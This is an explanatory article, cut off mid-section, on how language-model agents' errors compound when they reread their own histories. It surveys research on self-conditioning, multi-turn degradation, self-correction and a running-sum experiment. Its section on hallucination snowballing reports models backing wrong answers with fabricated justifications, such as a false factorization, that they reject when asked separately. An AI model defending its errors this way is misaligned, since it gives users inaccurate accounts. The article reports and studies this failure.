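# How rereading their own earlier mistakes affects language-model agents

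## What an agent rereads, and how errors can add up

A language model continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model run in a loop, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. Its actions can be web searches, file edits, game moves or purchases. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent works from a written record of what it has done so far, including its mistakes. Since 2023 researchers have been studying how those mistakes affect its later work.

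### The loop and the record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A surrounding program, the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends them to the model as one prompt. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can happen hundreds of times before the final message, and each prompt contains all of the previous one.

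The harness resends everything because the model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, says that every request carries the full conversation by default. A newer option lets the server hold the conversation for a few minutes so that it does not have to be sent again. When an agent at step 10 refers back to step 3, the model is therefore reading text about step 3, and it has no separate memory to check that text against. Developers may also write the model's earlier messages themselves, which lets experimenters plant mistakes in a record and observe what follows.

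A model's context is the text it gets when it produces its next output. An agent's history is the part of the context that records its own earlier outputs, actions and their results. Contexts have a maximum size, so a long history eventually has to shrink. Codex does this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary. Memory is text that sits outside the context and comes back into it later, such as notes, summaries or lessons from past runs. Memory used to depend largely on what users chose to save, but Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a programming agent, Claude Code, that now saves memories automatically. The world is the files, databases or game state that the agent's actions have changed, as opposed to the record of those actions.

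### A wrong date at step 3

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses flight booking as its example of an agent's work. Suppose that, in a similar task, a user wants to fly to Lisbon the day before a conference. At step 2 the agent opens the conference website and finds that the event starts on 15 May. At step 3 it writes down the travel date as 13 May, a day too early. In steps 4 to 9 it searches for flights on the 13th, checks their times and baggage allowances, reads reviews of the airlines and applies a discount, all without trouble. At step 10 it rereads its line from step 3 and buys a ticket for the 13th.

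Taken one at a time, steps 4 to 10 contain no mistake because each follows properly from the record, but the agent is still wrong. Sinha and colleagues make this distinction in their measurements. Their "step accuracy" counts a step as correct if it properly updates the state before it, even if that state was wrong, while their "task accuracy" requires that no step went wrong. Our booking agent would score well on step accuracy but fail on task accuracy.

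By now the error may also be in several places. It is in the history, as the line from step 3, and in the ticket the agent booked. If the agent saved a note that the trip begins on the 13th, the error is in memory too, and a new run next week will use that note to book the hotel. Deleting the line from the history doesn't cancel the ticket or remove the note. But the history also contains evidence against the mistake, because the date from the conference website is a few lines above it.

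### A constant chance of error

The simplest account of why long tasks fail needs no rereading at all. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. To find the length H that it completes with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, the agent has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999, about 693. A higher chance of success requires much shorter tasks. With p = 0.99, the agent has an 80% chance of getting through about 22 steps and a 90% chance of getting through about 10.

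For small error rates, halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Sinha and colleagues take this as good news, because an improvement in single steps that looks negligible on a short test can multiply that length. The pessimistic reading is older, and its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who worked at New York University and Meta. In March 2023, at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, LeCun argued against autoregressive models, which produce each token from the tokens before it. The argument is that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. On a later version of the slide presenting this argument, in *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun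 (2024) called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that these assumptions describe the systems people run. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself.

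Language models often recover from their own errors. Models that write out their reasoning can put down a wrong answer, revise it and end with a right one, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. A commenter under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, thought this settled the matter. I think it refutes the claim that error can only grow with length, but it doesn't show how often a model recovers, or from which errors.

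*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the other assumption. It divides the tokens into a few key ones, which keep the output coherent over long distances, and a large remainder with a much lower error rate. With k key tokens out of n, and error rates e_key and e_non for the two groups, the chance of a correct output is (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k). For small error rates, this is almost the same as if every token had the average rate, so uneven rates alone don't make long outputs more reliable. Reliability improves if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the output does. That seems plausible for many agent tasks, where writing down the date matters far more than opening one more page of reviews, but it needs to be measured for each kind of task.

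Recovery changes the arithmetic more. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back at each step. Say the agent leaves the track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10%. Departures and returns balance when the agent is on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time, and that share holds however long the task runs. But to recover, the agent needs something to reveal the error. Miranda has in mind a strict checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the formal language Lean. The airline's website wouldn't catch the mistake in the Lisbon trip, because a ticket for the 13th is valid. And if the fare is non-refundable, finding the mistake at step 11 lets the agent correct the record but not undo the purchase.

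### Errors that depend on the record

The other three ways of going wrong all come from what the agent reads.

Long-context degradation is the loss of accuracy that comes from the length of the context, even when everything in it is correct. Anthropic calls the decline in a model's ability to recall information as the context fills up "context rot". It attributes the decline to the n² pairs of tokens a model has to keep track of in a context of n tokens, and to training data that contains more short texts than long ones. The decline is gradual. In the Lisbon example, the context holds so many fares and reviews by step 10 that the agent may fail to use the conference date, even if it has made no earlier mistakes.

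Self-conditioning is the rise in a model's chance of making new errors when its history contains its own earlier errors. For example, the wrong date at step 3 might make the agent more likely to misread an unrelated baggage rule at step 7. Reusing the 13th of May at step 10 doesn't count, since the agent is only repeating an old mistake. Sinha and colleagues, who measured the effect in a running-sum task, suggest that it arises because much of a model's training consists of predicting the most likely next token, and after a string of wrong answers another wrong answer is likely. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few correct examples in its prompt, so developers can't simply train it away.

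An earlier version of this idea dates from when networks were much smaller. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) pointed out that text generators were trained to predict each word from the correct words before it, but in use had to continue from their own words, which might be wrong and were in any case unlike what they had seen in training. They called this mismatch exposure bias and warned that errors would quickly accumulate.

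Ranzato and colleagues showed that an obvious remedy, mixing the network's own words into the training input, can teach it new errors. Suppose the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far written "I took a walk". If the training target is still the original fifth word, the network will learn to write "walk" again. The training therefore has to reward sensible ways of continuing after a mistake, as well as expose the network to its mistakes. The researchers' method started with an ordinarily trained network, gradually let it write more of each sentence, and scored the finished sentence. It beat the methods they compared it with on summarization, translation and image captioning.

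Exposure bias also fits poorly with LeCun's formula, though people often present them as one argument. A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* defends the formula with a chess example in which the model writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't, treats this as true from then on, and drifts into nonsensical moves. In that example the chance of error rises after the first mistake, but the formula keeps it constant. If the example is typical, (1 − e)^n is the wrong curve even for a model that never corrects itself.

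The 2015 diagnosis may not fully fit current models. Developers now train models partly by letting them attempt whole tasks and rewarding success. During that training, a model continues from its own text, including its mistakes. This should weaken exposure bias, but experiments are needed to show whether it also removes self-conditioning.

Finally, an agent can go wrong by carrying forward a wrong or outdated note. Sinha and colleagues quote an example from other researchers' annotations of failed runs in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The agent's notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had found there, and this "set a precedent for all subsequent memory outputs to ignore key details". A note can also do harm even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the agent correctly saves the departure time of the Lisbon flight, and the airline then reschedules the flight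 to leave two hours earlier. If the agent books a taxi based on the note, its user will get to the airport too late, but a search of the agent's history would find no errors.

These causes mix in a real failure, but experimenters can separate them by changing the record. If they replace a faulty history with a correct one of the same length, self-conditioning should disappear while long-context degradation remains. If they start again with an empty context, both should disappear, though a bad note will survive if the agent loads it from memory at the start of the new run. Neither change removes the constant chance of error. If errors occur only at this constant rate, an agent that has come through 50 steps should be no more likely to fail at the next one than it was at the beginning, which researchers can check against records of real tasks.

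Records can also help an agent. Anthropic describes a Claude agent playing the video game Pokémon that kept maps, running tallies and notes on which attacks worked against which opponents. When its context was reset, it read the notes and continued plans that took hours, which it could not have done without them. The record that contains the wrong date, the 13th of May, also contains the conference date that would show it is wrong. Rereading might therefore make an agent more likely to recover from a mistake, more likely to make further errors, or both.

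## Wrong answers that a model goes on to defend

A language model rereads its own words even within a single answer, so an early mistake can affect later sentences without any agent loop. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-4 and in gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. They used the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model supported one false statement with others that it rejected when asked about them separately.

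### A false factorization

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the right answer was always yes. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The right answer was always no for the senator and flight questions. A model that answered wrongly could therefore support its answer only with a specific false claim, such as a pair of factors or a flight that wasn't on the list.

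GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40% of the time, probably because people usually answer such questions before explaining. But a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. If some standard conjectures about computation are true, checking whether a large number is prime or tracing a route through many flights takes more computation than that. So the models often guessed the answer before writing an explanation that could have informed it.

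When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said it wasn't. In the original answer, however, GPT-4 had already written "No". The natural next sentence gives factors, and because 9677 is prime, any factors given will be wrong. The model can avoid this error by retracting the "No", which GPT-4 did in a few cases.

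GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. When asked separately about the false claims in their justifications, GPT-4 rejected 87% and ChatGPT 67%. The gap was much wider on prime numbers, where GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its false factorizations and ChatGPT only 37%. ChatGPT's errors there may come more from poor arithmetic than from defending an earlier wrong answer.

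These recognition rates may also be too high. The reply that counted as recognition was always "no", so a model biased towards "no" would have appeared to recognize its mistakes, and GPT-4 had just wrongly answered "no" to three quarters of the questions about primes. A change of prompt gives firmer evidence that the models could answer the questions correctly. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", which made the models reason before answering, GPT-4's error rate fell to 4% and ChatGPT's to 9%.

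Snowballing could still begin partway through the reasoning. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then invented the third. GPT-4 still made 58 errors, and 55 of them contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

A false factorization, like the ticket for 13 May, follows from an earlier mistake, so it isn't evidence of self-conditioning. Testing for self-conditioning requires controlling the error rate in the history, as Sinha and colleagues later did.

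Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long factual answers, where the question doesn't call for a verdict at the start. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim without factual support was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims after a supported one, but an unsupported claim raised the risk of another by a larger factor.

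Errors might cluster only because some topics are harder. They still clustered when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, but this doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause, because an answer can move from an easy part of a topic to a hard one. In a further experiment, a stronger model's probabilities guided word choice only between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21–60% of the second fabrications, which suggests that earlier errors contribute to later ones. However, guidance from a stronger model might prevent errors anywhere in an answer, including those that no earlier error caused.

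### Early guesses in a conversation

In a conversation, a model may commit to an answer before the user has supplied all the facts. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that the fight is with his sister, then gives Jay's rate, his target and the melting rate.

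Suppose the model answers before the last message, which mentions the melting. It divides 60 snowballs by 20 an hour and gets three hours. With 8 snowballs melting each hour, Jay's net gain is only 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. Once the last message arrives, the model has to discard an answer that was reasonable when it wrote it.

The researchers prepared 600 instructions across six tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The researchers tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on mathematics. The models kept 95%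 of their original performance when the same pieces arrived in a single message, so rewording was not the main cause. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the split version. A conversation received the score of its best attempt, while a single-turn test allowed only one attempt, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper.

The models mostly became less reliable. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues took the 90th percentile of the ten scores as the best case and the 10th as the worst. Splitting the instruction lowered the best case by 16% on average, but more than doubled the gap between the best and worst cases. The same model could often solve a split problem in one run and fail it in another.

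The timing of the first answer helps to explain this. In programming and mathematics, the two tasks where timing varied enough to compare, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Individual models also generally scored higher when they first answered later, so differences between strong and weak models can't account for the pattern. But no one controlled when the models answered, and some problems that prompt early answers may also be harder to solve.

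Later attempts also seemed to build on earlier ones. The last attempt in a split conversation was typically 20–300% longer than an answer to the whole instruction, and even correct programs were 27% longer. Laban and colleagues attribute the extra length to assumptions the model made in early attempts and never removed.

Their clearest evidence that the earlier conversation does harm comes from a test in which the simulated user ended a split conversation by restating every piece of the task in one message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. Without the preceding conversation, the same pieces in one message gave 90.9. The remaining 14-point gap comes from having the conversation in the context, since the final message contained everything needed. Some of the gap may be due to the extra length rather than the wrong attempts.

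In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models get lost because they misunderstand what users mean, not because they lack the ability. Restating the request partly helped, which fits this view. The remaining 14 points are harder to explain this way, unless the old attempts still affected how GPT-4o read the restated request.

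Newer models still have the problem, though less on some tasks. Laban's team reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports an average drop of 36 percentage points across eight models. Two of them, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn programming condition. Adding discussion that didn't change the task lowered the eight models' accuracy by another 4 points, so some of the loss doesn't depend on the user supplying new requirements.

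*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) made the test harder with a simulated user who added details, changed earlier ones and switched between related tasks, doing each twice in a conversation. GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on repairs to real software. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost just 2 points on the software repairs. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on them, largely because it used up its allowed tool calls, which is a different failure from keeping an old answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied models that could search documents and found that at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

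### Whether it matters who made the mistake

A model that can reject a false claim in a new session may still fail to correct it when asked to check its work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes performed worse after trying. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable external feedback or when developers had trained it for the purpose on a large scale.

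A model might fail to correct itself because it can't find the error, or because it treats its own text differently from other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the second possibility by comparing how models handle errors in their own output with how they handle identical errors from an outside source. The blind-spot rate, which measures failure to correct the model's own errors, averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Adding the word "Wait" cut the rate by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the ability to correct themselves. Tsui attributes the blind spot partly to training on human demonstrations and preferences, which favour polished answers over answers that contain a mistake and its correction.

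In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the effect of a claim's apparent source. Chat models receive text in messages labelled as coming from the user, a tool, the model itself or the system that sets the model's instructions. The researchers planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and kept only the tasks in which the model continued for two turns without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, either without changing anything else or after they had repeated the claim verbatim in a message with a different label.

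The table gives the share of 30 arithmetic tasks in which each model named the planted claim and rejected it.

| Model | Claim only in own reasoning | Repeated as a user message | Repeated in a system memory block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning model) | 77% | 93% | 93% |

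At least one outside label gave a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 pairings of a model with one of three problem types. One exception involved gpt-oss-20B, because it already caught most of the errors without relabelling.

Repetition alone explains little of this. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning, the rate rose only from 17% to 23%. The rate was 40% when the claim appeared between plain tags with no source label, and 70% when it appeared in the memory block. But it was only 30% when the block kept the same system label and had a nonsense word in place of "memory". So the apparent author can't be the whole explanation. The researchers put more weight on whether a model can treat a claim as a separate object to name and reject.

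A model could also get the answer right without naming the error. When the wrong claim was only in its own reasoning, Qwen's final answer was correct in 77% of tasks, usually because it worked the answer out again without mentioning the mistake. The memory block raised this only to 80%. Llama's rate fell from 70% to 57% with the block, though with 30 tasks that could be chance. An agent that recalculates this way can get the current answer right but leave the false claim uncorrected in its history, where a later step may read it.

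In another test, the researchers planted false claims in tasks that the models had previously solved. Qwen adopted the claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. The 83% is hard to reconcile with the 77% of correct answers above, probably because the tasks and prompts differed. Adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat the memory block as true and not verify it raised adoption of outside claims from 3.3% to 70%. A harness that tells an agent to rely on its saved notes could have the same effect.

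The source of a correction may matter too. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that a correct value helped agents when it appeared in a user's note but hurt them when it appeared in the history as the agent's own completed action.

The main change since Huang and colleagues' finding is the spread of training that rewards final success, under which a model benefits from noticing a mistake halfway. Tsui found that models trained this way produce many more phrases that signal a correction. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified the planted error every time, whatever its label. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, did so in 82% of about 17 tasks when simply asked to audit itself. Prompting methods from 2023 gave mixed results on the same kind of test. Self-Refine,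 in which a model criticizes and rewrites its answer, raised GPT-4o's rate of identifying the error from 32% to 63% but lowered Qwen's from 30% to 7%.

But a planted slip such as 5 × 16 = 96 is easier to catch than many errors that a capable model makes by itself. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes Li's finding that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did. The stronger models' errors were deeper and harder to correct. High scores on planted slips may therefore overstate how often a strong model would repair its own mistakes, even if it no longer defends mistakes just because it made them.

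## The running-sum experiment of 2025

Self-conditioning is hard to see in the records of real agents, because later steps may be harder than earlier ones and people can disagree about which step was the mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore built an addition task in which every step is equally easy and every answer is plainly right or wrong. They gave the model all the facts it needed and told it what to do at each turn, so a failure couldn't come from bad planning or missing knowledge.

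### One word per turn

The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each later turn it receives one word. It has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total.

The table shows three turns, using values from the researchers' example. The error in the fifth column, where the model writes 67 instead of 57 at turn 2, is invented.

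| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Total after a slip at turn 2 | Is the update correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | No |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 | Yes |

At turn 3 the total is still wrong, but the model has correctly subtracted 64 from its previous total. Turn accuracy, the main measure in the experiment, therefore counts turn 3 as correct. With one word per turn, turn accuracy is the same as step accuracy. If each answer were compared with the true total instead, a single mistake would make every later answer wrong, and the model would seem to keep making mistakes even if it never made another. This run fails on task accuracy from turn 2 onward. Because the values span a wide range, a second mistake is unlikely to cancel the first.

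Sinha and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A 50% chance of lasting 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of only 95.5% per step under the constant-error formula. Accuracy on individual turns also fell during the runs, which a constant error rate can't explain.

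When the researchers tested lookup and addition separately, with no running total to keep, the models stayed nearly perfect over long runs. When the models received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, they did better than on the full task, but their accuracy still declined slowly. The difficulty seems to come from keeping a total up to date while also looking up numbers.

The 15-turn figure isn't itself evidence of self-conditioning. A run counts towards task accuracy only until its first mistake, so every run still in the count has an error-free history. The first error must come from something else, such as chance or the growing length of the context. Self-conditioning can begin only after that error, so it can appear only in turn accuracy.

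### Histories with a chosen number of mistakes

To separate the effect of length from that of self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They made a chosen share of these answers wrong and measured how often the model got the next update right.

At turn 100, the model's context contains 99 earlier answers, whether they are right or wrong. Any loss of accuracy when all 99 are correct is therefore long-context degradation, and any further loss as the share of wrong answers rises can't be due to length.

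With a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers put more errors into it. Greater size had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

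Sinha and colleagues go further in one place and say that self-conditioning increases with model size. I'm less sure of that. A model that scores nearly 100% on a clean history can lose more accuracy than one that already struggles, so a larger drop doesn't have to mean greater sensitivity to errors.

The paper's explanation relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The running-sum prompt includes a few solved examples, but the history is a much longer list of them. If many of the history's 99 answers are wrong, the model has many examples of getting the sum wrong. Larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation, even when that is another mistake, which would explain why size doesn't help.

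This account suggests that the whole history should matter, not just the last few answers. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested something close to this in an independent experiment, reported in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. They had models translate long DNA sequences, swapping A with T and C with G. The correct translation of each item doesn't depend on the ones before it, so an early mistake can't carry over as it does in a running total. They took a model's partly finished output, corrupted some correct items or corrected some wrong ones, and had the model write the next item again.

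More errors in the earlier output made the next item more likely to be wrong. The accuracy of the whole output so far had roughly twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten items, as one would expect from the in-context-learning account. Corrupting correct items lowered accuracy more than correcting wrong ones raised it. Length had a separate effect, 95% of which had appeared by about the 67th item. The researchers estimated this effect statistically rather than by varying the length.

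Another possible reason for the result is that wrong items may have made the model lose its place. A model translating a long sequence has to work out its position, partly by matching its own output against the original. Losing its place would still be harm from its own earlier errors, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned to make mistakes from examples.

The artificial histories also differ from natural ones. In a natural run, an error is usually followed by a long stretch of correct updates to a wrong total. A history in which half the updates are wrong looks more like a task other than addition, and a model would produce one by itself only after its accuracy had already fallen a lot. The experiment establishes that errors in the history can cause more errors, but it is weaker evidence of how many more a single ordinary mistake causes.

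### How an error rate could climb

An invented example shows how self-conditioning could build up over a run. Suppose that a model's chance of error at each turn is

0.01 + 0.8 × (the share of its earlier answers that were wrong)

With a clean history the model makes a mistake 1% of the time. Once 1% of its earlier answers are wrong, its chance of error is 1.8%. More errors then enter the history, and the chance rises further. It stops rising when the chance of error equals the share of errors already in the history. Writing e for that rate,

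e = 0.01 + 0.8e, so e = 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05

The error rate eventually settles at 5% rather than 1%, although the model is no worse at addition than when it started. The rate rises slowly, averaging about 3.6% around turn 100 and 4.1% around turn 1,000 across many runs.

Individual runs differ widely from these averages. About 37% of runs get through 100 turns without a mistake, and their chance of error is still 1%. But if the model makes its first mistake at turn 2, half of its history is wrong, and its chance of error at turn 3 rises to 41%. A first mistake at turn 50 raises the chance of error on the next turn to only 2.6%. If the chance of error depends on the share of errors in the history, then early mistakes are much more dangerous than late ones, and a mistake becomes less harmful as correct answers accumulate after it.

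Self-conditioning doesn't make the first mistake come any sooner than it would at a constant 1% error rate. Eliminating it therefore doesn't help a user who needs a perfect run, because the run has already failed by the time the effect begins. It matters in tasks where an agent can still succeed after some errors or can repair them.

Real models may not follow a straight line like this one. In the unedited outputs that Amit and colleagues examined, only about half of the later items were right once 15% of the earlier ones were wrong. Some of that steep drop may be due to harder problems, which would cause errors both early and late.

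### Models that reason before they answer

In the tests described so far, the models had to answer immediately. Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which are trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer. These models didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

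The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that training with rewards for correct results may make the models less inclined to continue a text in the most likely way and more inclined to get the task right. The second is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns before the model sees its history, so the model works on each turn afresh, with less of its past to follow.

Training can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 models with thinking switched off did self-condition. They seem to need the reasoning in order to use whatever the training taught them. Reasoning without that training didn't prevent self-conditioning either. The researchers prompted Gemma3 models to think step by step and gave them histories containing artificial reasoning with a chosen rate of errors, and accuracy still fell as the errors increased. This comparison leaves both explanations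 open, because the Gemma3 models lacked the special training and also had their earlier reasoning in context.

The researchers tried removing the earlier reasoning from these prompted models' history too, but with only bare answers left there, the models stopped reasoning altogether. This is another case of models imitating their own record, though here they copied a way of working rather than mistakes.

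Sinha and colleagues read the thinking models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. This is a little surprising, since the natural way to continue a running sum is to start from the last answer. The models may have added up all the words again from the beginning, so that wrong totals in the history would do no harm. Starting over can protect an agent only if the original information is still in its context and doesn't take too long to go through again.

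A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that forgetting old reasoning protects a model. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the thinking model gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a string of 32 characters. The calculation took 196 tool calls, each depending on the results of earlier ones, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. On one provider, 34 runs produced a result, and 21 of those results were exactly right. Another 71 runs there produced none, some because the researchers had abandoned them during development.

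When the provider's software removed the model's earlier reasoning, success collapsed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving that reasoning word for word into the model's visible messages didn't help, possibly because the model depends on the exact format it saw in training. The experiments also differ because Sinha and colleagues had filled the history with errors, whereas the reasoning removed in Pai and Xian's experiment was mostly correct and the model was using it to keep its place. Deleting an agent's past reasoning removes both its mistakes and its working notes, and which loss matters more will depend on the task.

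Pai and Xian traced the wrong result in each failed MD5 run to a single mistake, most often in reordering the four numbers, which then affected the rest of the calculation. As in the Lisbon booking, the model carried an error forward, which doesn't require it to have become more error-prone.

Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't manage more than six words. GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models had no earlier answers to reread in a single turn, so this test measures how long a list they can handle, not how well they resist past mistakes. Thinking doesn't always give that resistance, as *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found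 with failed attempts at reasoning problems.

### Repairs without retraining

Sinha and colleagues tried three ways of helping models without changing their training. In the first, they prompted the model to check its previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in the early turns. But the checking produced so much text that they ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes through arithmetic errors.

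The second repair was majority voting. At each turn, Gemma3 12B produced several direct answers, and the most common one became its reply. The researchers allowed it as much total text as it would have used to reason step by step. Voting helped only a little, much less than reasoning did. One likely reason is that all the votes come from a model reading the same history. Voting cancels mistakes that vary between attempts, but an error that the history makes likely will appear in many of them.

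Voting worked better for Pai and Xian when the voters started with a clean context. In their hardest version of the MD5 task, one copy of the model directed the calculation while other copies did the arithmetic. Three copies worked on each operation without seeing the rest of the run, and taking the majority answer removed almost all the arithmetic slips. Voting on the arithmetic did not help the directing copy, which had the long history in its context and made most of the mistakes that ruined a run.

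The third repair was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. The smaller the window, the better the models did. A smaller window removes more of the earlier errors but also shortens the context, so some of the gain could come from the shorter context. The window also can't correct a wrong total. If the last answer is ten too high, the model can add every later number correctly and still be ten too high.

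A window suits this task because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word, but most agent tasks also require older information. With a window of five steps, the agent booking the Lisbon trip would have lost the conference website by step 10, leaving only the wrong date it had copied into each search. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and take the result as support for a broader approach, in which developers manage the context so that fewer errors accumulate in it.

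### A counter that stayed ten too high

A running total can be wrong because the model makes a new mistake or because it carries an old one forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied the second problem with an even simpler quantity. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each record contained a code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with the count of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had already appeared, the model had to say so instead of giving the sum.

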